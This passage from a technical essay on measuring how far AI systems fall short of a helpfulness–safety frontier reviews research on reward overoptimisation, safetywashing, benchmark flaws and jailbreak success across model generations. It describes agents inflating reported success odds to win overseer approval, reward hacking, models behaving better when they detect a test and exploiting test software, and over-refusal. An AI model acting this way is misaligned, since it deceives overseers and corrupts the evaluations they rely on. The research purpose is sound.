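With τ₀ = 0.25 and 100 such capabilities, τ is about 0.35 at a width of 1,000 and 0.26 at a width of 10,000. The safety gain available while all capabilities stay fixed rises from 0.81 to 0.86 of the budget, and can't exceed 0.866 however wide the model is. But if the number of capabilities grows in proportion to the width, the incidental part doesn't shrink.

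The sign of the overlap also matters. A random direction is as likely to be less than 90 degrees from v as more, so incidental overlap should raise a capability about as often as it lowers it. In the early RLHF experiments, small models lost ability and large ones gained some. Shrinking overlap could explain why the losses disappeared, but not why large models gained ability, which requires overlap with a positive effect.

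Young proposes testing the prediction by measuring each capability's tax rate across a family of models of different widths. A rate that keeps falling as width increases would indicate incidental overlap, and one that levels off would indicate intrinsic overlap. The paper leaves this test to future work. It shows that the theory fits earlier results, but Young acknowledges that many other theories would too.

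Such a test would need to measure the directions inside the model, because benchmark losses don't reliably indicate the angle. When Xie and colleagues trained the same model on restated R1-ACT responses, it reached the same safety score but lost less than half as much reasoning performance. In Young's terms, training on the original responses had probably moved the model in directions that harmed reasoning without making it safer.

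The theory is also limited to small changes near the base model and to average behaviour over many prompts, so it doesn't cover attackers who search for the worst case. It assumes that moving along c improves the capability. If training has already brought a capability to a peak, a small move in any direction lowers it slightly, and the first-order theory doesn't include that loss.

### What the impossibility theorems prove

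A theorem can establish that a trade-off is forced, but only under its assumptions. In *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma*, Lovén, Do and colleagues (2026) consider an agent that chooses an action and reports the probability that the action will succeed. An overseer approves the action if the reported probability meets a threshold. The agent should choose the most useful action (helpfulness), report its true chance of success (calibration) and always receive approval (autonomy). They prove that no agent can do all three perfectly if the most useful action sometimes has a chance of success below the threshold.

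The proof uses a task of that kind. A fully helpful agent chooses the most useful action, and a calibrated agent reports that action's true chance of success. An agent that does both reports a chance below the threshold, so the overseer is unlikely to approve the action and the agent isn't fully autonomous. If the threshold is sharp, an agent can have any two of the properties, but it can be both calibrated and fully autonomous only if every such task also has a reliable, less useful action.

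Suppose the most useful action succeeds 95 per cent of the time on four fifths of tasks and 60 per cent of the time on the rest, and the overseer requires at least 85 per cent for approval. A perfectly helpful and calibrated agent then gets approval on 80 per cent of tasks. Training won't necessarily produce such an agent. If the calibration penalty is the squared error of the report, claiming 85 per cent instead of 60 adds a penalty of only 0.0625, and the reward for approval may well be larger.

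The result depends on a strict definition of calibration, which requires the correct probability on every task. A weaker and more common definition requires only that actions reported as 88 per cent likely to succeed do succeed 88 per cent of the time. In the example, the average success rate is 0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 60 = 88 per cent. An agent could therefore report 88 per cent on every task, satisfy the weaker definition and always get approval. Lovén and colleagues point this out, but object that such reports are useless to an overseer who has to decide about individual tasks.

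Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2025) make a much broader claim about RLHF in *Position*. They argue that no procedure can at once represent the values of a very large and diverse population, withstand a wide range of attacks and changes in conditions, and remain computationally tractable. They estimate that the number of operations needed for the first two grows exponentially with the number of dimensions that describe the context.

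They provide proof sketches and an informal statement instead of a full proof, and acknowledge that worst-case reasoning may overstate the resources needed. Their definition of representativeness is also weaker than the argument suggests. It requires only that the estimated average value of a policy be within ε of the population's true average. If people's ratings run from 0 to 1, a random sample of about 18,500 people estimates the average for one policy to within 0.01 with 95 per cent confidence, however large the population. The definition doesn't address finding a good policy, which may still be very hard, or the fact that an average can hide a minority that the policy serves badly.

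Aran Nayebi's *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (2025) treats alignment as a problem of communication. N agents, some of them human, have to reach approximate agreement on M objectives with high probability. Nayebi proves that in the worst case the number of bits they must exchange grows at least in proportion to

M N² log(1/ε),

where ε is the permitted disagreement. Twice as many objectives doubles this minimum, and twice as many agents quadruples it. The bound holds however much computing power the agents have. But it limits how cheaply they can agree, not how well a system can score, and the worst case may be far from any problem that developers actually face. Nayebi also gives procedures that do reach agreement, so the result is a cost that grows with the size of the problem and not a proof that alignment is impossible.

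### Why an infeasible corner says little about distance

A proof that no system can be perfect on every objective excludes only one point, the ideal corner. The frontier could pass just short of that corner or far below it. System B from the first section scores 80 on helpfulness and 80 on safety. Even if (100, 100) is infeasible, the frontier could pass through (80, 80), leaving B unable to improve both scores at once, or through (99, 99), leaving B 19 points short on each.

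The trilemma theorem also holds for both good and bad systems, so it doesn't explain any of the difference between them. In the approval example, an agent could choose the most useful actions but report 80 per cent on every task, and the overseer would never approve anything. The honest agent dominates this one because it is equally helpful, better calibrated and more autonomous, yet the theorem holds for both.

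Sahoo and colleagues similarly say that current RLHF systems have "vast room for improvement before hitting theoretical limits". A developer who cites their trilemma to excuse a biased model would need separate evidence that the model is near those limits.

A theorem can be used to estimate distance from the frontier only if it quantifies what is feasible. The exact reward limit in the previous section does this for each KL divergence. The trilemma does it for one point in the example, where a perfectly helpful and calibrated agent gets approval on 80 per cent of tasks. If the overseer raises the threshold to 96 per cent, the approval rate drops to zero, although the agent's abilities haven't changed.

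## How faulty or missing objectives distort the estimate

Every estimate of distance from the frontier assumes that its objectives are the right ones. If a score measures the wrong thing, or no score covers something that matters, training can bring a system closer to the measured frontier while making it worse for its users. A poor set of objectives can also make a good system look inferior.

### Optimising a faulty reward

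Overoptimisation happens when a model's proxy reward keeps rising while its true reward falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured it with GPT-3 models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they trained smaller proxy reward models on most of those labels. They then optimised language models against each proxy and tracked the gold score.

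Write d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. The gold score, set to zero at the start, followed

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d).

The coefficient α determines the early gains and β the later losses. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so they could withstand more optimisation. The team chose the best-of-n formula using results for n up to 1,000, and the formula then predicted the results for n up to 60,000.

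Gold reward peaks where its derivative is zero, at d = α/(2β) for best-of-n and d = exp(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning. Suppose α = 1 and β = 0.25. Best-of-n then peaks at d = 2, which is a divergence of 4 nats, with a gold reward of 1. At 9 nats the gold reward falls to 0.75. An evaluator who plots proxy reward against divergence will put both the 4-nat and 9-nat models on the frontier, because the 9-nat model has more proxy reward. In gold reward, the 4-nat model dominates the 9-nat model because it has more reward and less divergence.

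A proxy can also make a training method look better than it is. In the reinforcement learning experiments, adding a KL penalty raised the proxy reward at a given divergence but did not measurably raise the gold reward. Judged by the proxy alone, the penalty would have appeared to move models towards the frontier. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

Gao and colleagues distinguish several causes. Random error in the proxy wastes part of the optimisation. If the gold reward has three times the variance of an independent, normally distributed error, gold reward rises by only three quarters as much as proxy reward. This error slows the gains in gold reward but never reverses them. They attribute the reversal mainly to responses unlike those the reward model was trained on. For example, a reward model that has learned to score longer answers higher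 will keep doing so after extra length stops helping.

The models in these experiments are long out of date, and the gold standard was also a model, so the results don't capture any gap between what annotators choose and what people want. However, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same pattern in methods that train no separate reward model. It fitted the reinforcement learning formula to these methods, using GPT-4's judgements as a proxy for true reward. Correcting for length changed the trade-off between win rate and divergence but did not eliminate the overoptimisation.

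### Why the damage grows as the KL penalty shrinks

Monteiro Paes and colleagues, who derived the exact reward limit in the fifth section, also worked out what an imperfect reward costs. Let r be the true reward, e(y) the proxy's error on response y, and π* the best policy for the true reward at penalty strength λ. The best policy for the proxy multiplies the probability of each response under π* by

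w(y) = exp(e(y)/λ) / E*[exp(e/λ)],

where E* is the average over π*'s responses. Their formula for the lost true reward then simplifies to

loss = −Cov*(r, w).

The loss is positive when the proxy overrates poor responses. An error that is the same for every response cancels out.

The base model from the fifth section earns a reward of 1 on 20 per cent of its responses and 0 on the rest. Suppose one response in a hundred is a failure that the proxy reward model wrongly scores at 1.5, and the proxy scores all the others correctly. The table shows the best policy for the proxy at three penalty strengths.

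| λ | Proxy reward | True reward | Best true reward at this λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.361 | 0.90 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| 0.217 | 1.14 | 0.65 | 0.96 |
| 0.109 | 1.42 | 0.17 | 1.00 |

Each of these models is exactly on the proxy's frontier, so its measured distance is zero. But the true shortfall grows from 0.11 for the first model to 0.83 for the last, which does worse than the base model. Monteiro Paes and colleagues describe the effect of the error as growing exponentially. That is correct for the weights w, but the loss can't exceed the range of the true reward.

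The proxy's fault in the example would be much easier to detect by checking the trained model's responses than the base model's. The proxy is right about 99 per cent of the base model's responses, but at the smallest λ, 83 per cent of the trained model's responses are failures that the proxy overrates.

### Averaging reward models

One common defence is to train several reward models and average their scores. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that, at a fixed λ, the true reward of the resulting policy approaches the best possible value at a rate of n^(−1/2) for n reward models. Quadrupling the number of models therefore halves the bound on the expected loss. The proof assumes bounded rewards, reward models drawn independently from one distribution, and model errors that average to zero on every response.

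The last assumption is doubtful because if annotators favour confident answers, every reward model trained on their choices will probably reward such answers too, and averaging preserves the shared error. In the example, an ensemble whose members all score the deceptive failure at 1.5 is no better than a single model. But if only one member in ten makes this error, the average score is 0.15, and even at the smallest λ the true reward stays above 0.99. Averaging can therefore help when the errors are partly shared. Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues reported in 2023 that ensembles reduce this kind of exploitation without eliminating it.

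More preference data helps too, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied a model in which responses have independent, normally distributed rewards with standard deviation σ. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K, no policy can gain more than

σ √( 2 min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } ),

where p is the share of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. If p is 0.01, then 300,000 comparisons can support a budget of about 8.7 nats. Ten times as many comparisons add only 2.3 nats and raise the ceiling by 12 per cent. Past the supported budget, a frontier drawn from the proxy can go on rising although no policy based on those data could earn more true reward.

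In their experiments, a 70-billion-parameter reward model supplied the labels, and the highest gold reward grew roughly in line with √(log M). The slow growth is more certain than its exact form. For the smallest proxy, with 0.6 billion parameters, √(log M) and log M fitted almost equally well (R² of 0.992 and 0.990), and log M fitted slightly better when the labels were noisy. In tests on the two larger proxies, √(log M) fitted better.

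A faulty reward makes the distance to the frontier look too small for systems optimized heavily for that reward and too large for systems optimized less for it. An evaluator can detect this by scoring successive versions of a model with a judge that wasn't used in training, preferably a panel of people, and seeing where that score stops rising. Disagreement within an ensemble of reward models is a cheaper warning sign, but it misses errors that all the models share.

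### Leaving an objective out

Optimizing a perfectly accurate score can still do harm if the score covers only some of what people value. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), model a person who asks a robot to improve the world but lists only some of what she cares about. The world has L attributes, s = (s₁, …, s_L), and her utility U(s) increases with each of them. A state is feasible if C(s) ≤ 0, where C also increases with each attribute, so the attributes compete for limited resources. The robot receives a proxy utility that depends on fewer than L attributes, and it moves through feasible states until it maximizes that proxy.

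If the robot's path settles at some state, every omitted attribute has reached its lowest possible value there, because lowering it freed resources for the attributes in the proxy. This need not be bad overall, but a second theorem gives conditions under which it is. If the feasible states with U(s) ≥ u form a closed and bounded set for every utility level u, then optimising any such proxy eventually drives utility down to any given level, provided that some omitted attribute can fall far enough. Loosely, the condition means that going far enough in any direction makes the world either impossible or worse than u. The guarantee fails if these sets are not all closed and bounded.

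Suppose a robot starts at (0, 0) and can change two attributes, a and b, subject to e^a + e^b ≤ 2. Utility is U = a + b, but the robot is rewarded only for a. Raising a to 0.5 forces b down to −1.05, for a utility of −0.55. Raising a to 0.69 forces b down to −5.07, for a utility of −4.38. Because a must stay below ln 2 ≈ 0.693, the robot gives up more and more of b for smaller and smaller gains in a.

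Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a recommendation system with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity of content and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the attributes, and their squares can add up to at most 100. Suppose the system starts at (1, 1, 7, 7), with a utility of 16, and its designers reward only revenue and engagement. If revenue and engagement rise equally while diversity and well-being fall equally, utility climbs to 20 at (5, 5, 5, 5) and then drops to 14.1 at (7.1, 7.1, 0, 0). Utility falls no further, because under this constraint pushing an attribute below zero frees no resources.

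Every state along that path is on the Pareto frontier. Each uses all the available resources, so no attribute can rise unless another falls. The omission moved the system to a bad position on the frontier, as with the model that refuses everything, and no measure of distance from the frontier would have shown the problem.

Omitting an objective can make a good system look dominated by another existing system. Here are systems B and E from the first section, with invented factual-accuracy scores.

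| System | Helpfulness | Safety | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 80 | 80 | 55 |
| E | 65 | 80 | 90 |

On helpfulness and safety alone, B dominates E, so E looks 15 points short. With accuracy included, neither dominates the other. Adding an objective never makes an undominated system dominated unless another system ties with it on all the original objectives. Omitting an objective can therefore make the possible improvement on the listed objectives look too large, but never too small. The estimate also misses any shortfall on the omitted objective. If someone could build a system at (80, 80, 90), B would be 35 points short on accuracy, but a test without accuracy would show no gap.

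Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyse two remedies. If the robot holds every omitted attribute constant, gains on a suitable proxy are gains in utility, but it is hard to protect a large set of attributes that nobody has listed. The other remedy is for the person to revise the proxy at regular intervals. In the worst case this achieves nothing, because the robot could ruin an omitted attribute for a trivial gain before she reacts. If the robot never wastes resources and changes the world slowly enough, she can secure steady improvement by rewarding the attributes with the highest ratio

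(∂U/∂sᵢ) / (∂C/∂sᵢ),

which is the extra utility per unit of resources. At (1, 1, 7, 7) the ratio is 1/2 for revenue and engagement and 1/14 for the other two, so the designers' proxy was the right one at first. At (5, 5, 5, 5) all four ratios are 1/10, and it is time to stop. A combination of the two remedies reaches the best state. These results assume smooth utility with diminishing returns, and a person who can observe every attribute. That is a lot to ask of designers who left out community well-being because it was so hard to measure.

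The closest equivalent for evaluators is to test, before and after training, abilities and behaviour that the training did not target. They can also ask people who prefer an apparently dominated system what they like about it.

### Objectives that overlap

Two scores with different names may also measure much the same thing. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) examined how far safety tests measure general capability. They gave each of 26 chat models a capability score by combining its results on 12 benchmarks, with weights chosen to capture as much of the variation between models as possible. The combined score accounted for about 71 per cent of that variation. They then compared the models' ranking on this score with their ranking on each safety test.

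Developers used two tests as measures of alignment: MT-Bench, where a language model grades conversations, and Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers. Their rank correlations with capability were 0.79 and 0.62. The capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 0.68 on average, so the alignment tests were hardly more distinct from capability than those benchmarks were from each other. A developer could therefore present a larger model as progress in safety, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing.

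A high correlation does not prove overlap, since the developers of the most capable models may also put the most work into safety. The test questions can provide better evidence. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) discusses BBQ, a test of social bias. One question says that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A model that answers "John" may be biased, or it may just reason badly. The paper reports that model rankings on BBQ accuracy agreed more closely with rankings on reasoning tests than with rankings on other bias tests.

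Their study covered 53 models and, after exclusions, 48 benchmarks. Tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more strongly related to capability tests than to one another. More capable models tended to do worse on privacy and unsafe behaviour. Models that did well on refusal tended to do badly on over-refusal, and the case for modelling these two as separate underlying traits was stronger than for any other pair of concepts. This negative correlation contradicts the near-zero one in the audit of 21 models described in the fourth section, and supports treating refusal and over-refusal as separate objectives that conflict.

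*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) found mixed results when it ran four safety benchmarks for agents on up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. One of them, R-Judge, tests whether a model can tell if records of an agent's actions are unsafe. Whether R-Judge looked like a capability test depended on the metric. Balanced accuracy had a correlation of 0.71 with scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, but the share of harmless records that a model recognised as harmless had a correlation of only 0.16.

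A benchmark can also score a model as safe because it is incapable. AgentHarm measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes, so a failed attempt counts as safe. Llama-3.1-8B, one of the weakest models, had the highest AgentHarm safety score of the 18 models that completed the three main benchmarks, but it was close to the bottom at resisting instructions hidden in the data its tools return. Weak models don't always score well, though. Mistral-Nemo had even less scientific knowledge and scored only 0.35, compared with 0.89 for Llama-3.1-8B. AgentHarm scores also had a correlation of 0.72 with scores on a separate test of resistance to jailbreaks, after an adjustment for knowledge. Both tests measure compliance with harmful requests, and the correlation suggests that they capture something other than knowledge.

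The direction of the error depends on how the tests overlap. When a safety score rises with general ability, a weak but well-behaved model looks too far from the frontier and a capable but careless one looks too close. When a test counts a model's failure at a task as safe behavior, the weak model looks too close. Overlapping tests also distort averages. If three tests of one skill each show a gap of 10 points and a fourth, unrelated test shows none, the average gap is 7.5 points instead of the 5 points it would be if each skill counted once.

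To check for overlap, an evaluator can compare models of similar capability, or subtract the part of each safety score that capability predicts. Small samples of models are unreliable for this. Wang and colleagues first found a correlation of −0.64 between R-Judge and AgentHarm across seven models, which suggested a trade-off, but the correlation was +0.02 across 18 models. In tests of agents, counting refusals separately from failed attempts would show which models simply lack the ability to complete the task.

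### Scores that do not carry over to use

Even a distinct and relevant objective needs a scoring rule that rewards the right behaviour. R-Judge's main score is F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged records that are unsafe) and recall (the share of unsafe records that the model flags). About 52.7 per cent of the records are unsafe, so a program that flags everything has a precision of 0.527 and a recall of 1, which gives

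F1 = 2 × 0.527 / 1.527 = 0.690.

Wang and colleagues found that five of 21 models had lower F1 scores than the useless program, although all five could distinguish safe from unsafe records to some extent. A frontier drawn with F1 would therefore place the program ahead of these models. The program scores only 0.5 on balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates on safe and unsafe records. Adding a few such trivial programs to every comparison would expose metrics with this flaw.

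Discarded answers cause a similar problem. The InjecAgent scores in the same study count only outputs in a valid format, and the valid share ranged from 38.7 to 100 per cent. Suppose 40 per cent of a model's outputs are valid and attacks succeed in a tenth of those. The reported rate is 10 per cent, but the rate over all attempts could be from 4 to 64 per cent. Wang and colleagues therefore also calculated the scores twice more, counting all invalid outputs first as safe and then as successful attacks.

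**Judge error.** A judge that adds five points to every system leaves distances in points unchanged, but one that favours a particular style moves some systems closer to the frontier and others further away. Desai and colleagues found signs that judges influence the results. When they separated benchmarks scored by a language model from all the others, sharing that format strongly predicted whether two benchmarks ranked models alike, while sharing a concept did not. Two objectives scored by a language model may therefore agree partly because of the judge. A simple way to test for this is to replace the judge. In Wang and colleagues' study, a second grader gave nearly the same ranking on jailbreaks (0.98), but agreement on AgentHarm's refusal rates was only 0.69. Two judges can agree and both be wrong, so the human labels described in the fourth section are still necessary.

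**Contamination.** Test questions and answers often leak into training data. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, concludes that benchmark scores remain useful but need protection against such leaks. Suppose two models would both score 80 on new questions, but one has seen part of the test and scores 90. That model then defines the frontier, and the other appears to be 10 points short of it even though they would score the same on new questions. If every model has seen the test, all the scores are inflated, and the room for improvement below the maximum score looks too small. Fresh or private questions of the same difficulty reveal the problem, because a contaminated model's score drops more than other models' scores.

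Benchmarks can lose their value even if their questions haven't leaked. Ulurmak and Kurban cite an analysis of 60 widely used benchmarks, 29 of which had high or very high saturation, meaning they no longer separated the best models well. On saturated benchmarks, distances among the best models will look small whatever the real differences are, and the remedy is to use harder questions.

**Recognising a test.** A model that detects it is being tested may behave better than it would in use. Its measured distance from the frontier is then too small, and models that behave the same in both settings look too far away. Ulurmak and Kurban describe experiments that compare behaviour under monitored and unmonitored conditions. They also describe a report from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, in which models exploited visible test cases or the test software instead of doing the task.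 They treat the METR cases as examples from particular set-ups, not as evidence of how common such behaviour is.

An evaluator can check whether a model behaves differently when it recognises a test by giving it the same tasks with and without signs of a test, such as fictional company names or a visible scoring script. If the model behaves worse without these signs, its test scores are too high. If it behaves the same, it may still have recognised the test from another clue. Records of behaviour in real use would be better evidence, but they can be hard to compare across systems because different users make different requests.

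## Telling a system's progress from a shift of the frontier

A system that scored 70 last year and scores 75 now has improved, but it may be further from the frontier than before. If the best feasible score rose from 80 to 90 over the same year, the shortfall grew from 10 points to 15. To separate the system's progress from the frontier's shift, an evaluator needs to know where the frontier was at both dates. Economists have the same problem with firms and countries, whose output can rise because they use existing technology better or because the technology has improved.

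### The Malmquist index

Economists usually separate a system's progress from a shift of the frontier with the Malmquist index. It is named after an economist who defined a similar index for consumers in 1953, according to Boussemart et al. (2003). Caves, Christensen and Diewert (1982), in *The Economic Theory of Index Numbers*, adapted that earlier index to production. The Malmquist index requires no prices, as *Biased Technical Change and the Malmquist Productivity Index* points out, which is convenient for objectives that have no price, such as harmlessness.

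Let x₀ and x₁ be a system's scores at two dates. D₀(x) is the efficiency of scores x against the first frontier, and D₁(x) is their efficiency against the second. Efficiency here is the 1/η of the second section, the fraction of the feasible scores that a system achieves. The index is

M = √( D₀(x₁)/D₀(x₀) × D₁(x₁)/D₁(x₀) ).

Each ratio compares the two versions of the system against a single frontier. Taking the geometric mean avoids having to choose between the frontiers. The same formula can be rearranged into two factors:

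M = D₁(x₁)/D₀(x₀) × √( D₀(x₀)/D₁(x₀) × D₀(x₁)/D₁(x₁) ).

The factor before the square root is catch-up, the change in the system's efficiency. The square root is the frontier shift, averaged over the system's old and new mixes of scores. *Productivity Growth, Technical Progress, and Efficiency Change in Industrialized Countries* (Färe, Grosskopf and colleagues, 1994) used this split to compare 17 countries between 1979 and 1988. All American productivity growth came from the frontier shift. Japan's productivity grew fastest, and almost half of its growth came from catch-up.

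Suppose a developer's system improves from 70 to 75 on both helpfulness and safety, while the frontier moves from (80, 80) to (90, 90).

| | First date | Second date | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| System's scores | 70 | 75 | 1.071 |
| Frontier at equal scores | 80 | 90 | 1.125 |
| Efficiency | 0.875 | 0.833 | 0.952 |

The system improved by 7.1 per cent and the frontier moved by 12.5 per cent, so the system's efficiency fell by 4.8 per cent (1.071 / 1.125 = 0.952).

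A related measure, the Malmquist–Luenberger indicator, uses directional distances and adds the two parts instead of multiplying them, as the survey *Operational Research* (2023) explains. The system's gain of 5 points is the frontier's shift of 10 points minus the 5 points by which the system fell further behind it.

Whether a system appears to have gained on the frontier can depend on whether the evaluator compares scores or error rates, a choice discussed in the second section. If a system's score rises from 60 to 80 while the frontier rises from 90 to 98, its efficiency rises from 0.67 to 0.82, but its error rate goes from four times the best feasible rate to ten times. An evaluator should therefore choose the scale before seeing the results.

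### When the mix of scores changes

*The Sources of Productivity Change in the Manufacturing Sectors* (O'Donnell, 2011) distinguishes movements of the frontier, movements towards or away from it, and movements around it. If the frontier stays at A (90, 60), B (80, 80) and C (60, 90), a developer who replaces a system at B with one at C has only chosen a different trade-off. Efficiency is 1 before and after, so the index is exactly 1.

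The result is harder to interpret if the frontier has moved in only one region. Suppose a rival at (64, 96) replaces C on the frontier while A and B stay where they were, and the developer's system goes from (70, 70) to (56, 84). The system's efficiency against the staircase frontier from the second section is 0.875 at both dates. The frontier did not move for the old mix of scores and moved by 6.7 per cent for the new one, so the averaged shift is 3.3 per cent and the index is 1.033. The developer could report productivity growth of 3.3 per cent for a system that lost 14 points of helpfulness and gained 14 points of safety. Neither version dominates the other, so users who care about both objectives are not necessarily better off when the index is above 1.

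O'Donnell's objection is more basic and applies when the comparison includes inputs such as money or compute. He considers a firm that makes 6 units of output from 6 of input and another that makes 3 from 4. The second is 25 per cent less productive, but the index shows no difference between them if both are on a frontier where returns vary with scale. He concludes that the index is reliable only in special cases, mainly when doubling all inputs doubles the feasible output.

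Multiplying the index for 2024–25 by the index for 2025–26 may not equal the index for 2024–26. A global version of the index avoids this problem by measuring every year against one frontier built from all years, but adding another year can then change the earlier results. Bolós and colleagues also describe a sequential version, in which each year's frontier includes all systems up to that year. This version suits language models because a result remains feasible after a developer withdraws the model that achieved it.

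### An application to prices

*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) applied the split to language models, with price as the input and a quality score from 0 to 100 as the output. The data combined prices for 318 models, collected from the marketplace OpenRouter on 28 March 2026, with Epoch AI's records of 3,237 models and 62 checked price records from 2020 to 2026.

| Period | Catch-up | Frontier shift | Index |
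|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter of 2023 to first quarter of 2024 | 0.733 | 2.909 | 2.132 |
| First to fourth quarter of 2024 | 0.994 | 4.133 | 4.107 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 to fourth quarter of 2025 | 1.035 | 1.000 | 1.035 |

Quality per dollar roughly quadrupled during 2024, almost entirely because the frontier moved. The year before, the frontier moved by a factor of 2.9 while efficiency fell by 27 per cent, so typical models improved but fell further behind the frontier. In the period shown in the last row, the frontier stood still and the whole gain of 3.5 per cent came from models catching up, which contradicts Du's conclusion that the frontier shift was the main driver in every period.

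Du assumed constant returns, which reduces the frontier to the best ratio of quality to price. Only two of the 318 models reached it in March 2026, both priced at $0.01 per million tokens. A model priced at $5 would need 500 times their quality score to match them, which is impossible on a scale that ends at 100 unless their scores are 0.2 or lower. The average efficiency of 0.087 therefore reflects this assumption as well as any overpricing. When Du allowed returns to vary, the models' new ranking had a correlation of 0.772 with the original.

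The study measures cost, not alignment, so the index would rise if a developer made a model cheaper by removing its safeguards and its quality score stayed the same. *Evaluation methods and empirical research on coastal environmental performance* (2024) uses the same split to track the environmental performance of Chinese harbour cities. In principle, the method could also include harm by treating harmful compliance like pollution, as an output that should be small. But the two studies of model safety over time described below do not use the split, and neither measures both of the error rates it would need.

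### Attack success across generations

Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026), in *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, tested four models that accept images as well as text, and later a successor to each. They used the same 726 adversarial prompts both times, half text only and half with images, and people rated the harmfulness of every response. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded.

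| Older and newer model | Older | Newer | Change in refusals of these prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, GPT-5 | 19 | 27 | far fewer |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9 | 19 | far fewer |
| Pixtral 12B, Pixtral Large | 62 | 55 | slightly fewer |
| Qwen VL Plus, Qwen Omni | 39 | 34 | more |

For GPT the whole increase came from prompts with images, where success rose from 9 to 27 per cent. On text alone it fell from 30 to 26. (These figures come from the paper's appendix. Its main text gives 4.3 per cent for GPT-4o on text alone, which would turn the fall into a large rise, but the changes that Ford and colleagues report match the appendix.)

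Seventeen people rated the first set of responses and twelve rated the second. If the later raters were stricter, all the newer models would look worse than they are. That could explain some of the rise for GPT and Claude, but a uniform change in strictness can't explain why two families got worse and two got better.

*Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (Mitra, 2026) studied four generations of Google's Gemma models, which grew from 7 to 31 billion parameters. An evolutionary search repeatedly altered and recombined attack prompts, and kept the best attack for each combination of strategy, encoding and type of harm. The original paper counted every non-refusal as a successful attack. The corrected version, dated November 2026, also requires that the judge, a language model with 8 billion parameters, rate the response as harmful. The corrected percentages are as follows.

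| | Gemma 1 | Gemma 2 | Gemma 3 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evolved attacks, harmful responses | 21.3 | 19.0 | 33.7 | 12.3 |
| Evolved attacks, all non-refusals | 59.4 | 45.5 | 68.7 | 33.9 |
| 400 fixed prompts, harmful responses | 5.2 | 5.2 | 11.3 | 4.6 |

Gemma 3 did worst in every row. Mitra ran the search three times per model, too few for a permutation test to give a p-value below 0.10, and so claims no statistical significance. The 400 fixed prompts provide separate evidence because all four models answered them. Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 differ by about three standard errors on these prompts, counting only the error from sampling prompts. Gemma 4's advantage over Gemma 1 and Gemma 2 on these prompts is well within the margin of error, so the evidence that it is the safest generation comes from the evolved attacks.

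The judge is another source of uncertainty. When a larger model reviewed 46 responses the judge had labeled harmful, it agreed on 34. It agreed on 18 of 21 for cybercrime, but only 11 of 19 for misinformation and copyright. Most of the successful attacks on Gemma 4 were in misinformation and copyright, so the judge may have overstated Gemma 4's attack success rate more than the other models'.

### Why attack success is not enough

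Neither study included harmless requests, so neither measured over-refusal. Suppose a model complies with 20 per cent of harmful requests and refuses 5 per cent of harmless ones. Its successor complies with 10 per cent of harmful requests. If the successor still refuses 5 per cent of harmless requests, it dominates the old model. If it refuses 15 per cent, the developer may only have made it more cautious, moving it along the same trade-off. Attack success halves in both cases, so that measure alone can't distinguish them.

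A rise in attack success is equally ambiguous. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused fewer of the adversarial prompts than their predecessors did. Their developers may have accepted more harmful answers in exchange for fewer refusals of legitimate questions, or the models may have got worse at recognising attacks, with no benefit to users. Ford and colleagues recommend treating refusal as a separate outcome, but refusing an adversarial prompt is usually right, so counting those refusals does not show whether the models refuse fewer legitimate questions.

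Comparing two models on both error rates shows only whether the new one dominates the old one. The successor with rates of 10 and 5 per cent has still fallen behind the frontier if the lowest feasible rate of harmful compliance at its over-refusal rate dropped from 15 per cent to 2 per cent in the meantime.

### A series from system cards

Developers sometimes publish both rates in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. Anthropic's cards include one test with requests that violate its usage policy and another with harmless requests on sensitive topics. The series below uses Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card* and two secondary accounts of later cards, *Claude Opus 4.5 Model Card Alignment and Safety* and *Section 8*. *Section 8* summarises part of the card for Claude Mythos Preview. The harmful rate is 100 per cent minus the published rate of harmless responses.

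| Model | Year | Harmful responses, % | Over-refusal, % | Card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4 | 2025 | 2.73 | not available | Opus 4.1 |
| Opus 4.1 | 2025 | 1.24 | 0.13 | Opus 4.1 for harm, Opus 4.5 for over-refusal |
| Opus 4.5 | 2025 | 0.22 | 0.23 | Opus 4.5 |
| Opus 4.6 | 2026 | 0.73 | 0.71 | Mythos Preview |
| Mythos Preview | 2026 | 2.16 | 0.06 | Mythos Preview |

Opus 4.5 dominates Opus 4.6 on the reported rates, but the test changed between the Opus 4.5 and Mythos Preview rows. For the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic added a category on illegal and controlled substances, split suicide and self-harm from eating disorders, and merged two categories on child sexual exploitation. Opus 4.6 failed up to 5 per cent of the time in the new category, which may explain part of its apparent decline from Opus 4.5. Among the other three models with both rates, those with fewer harmful responses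 over-refuse more.

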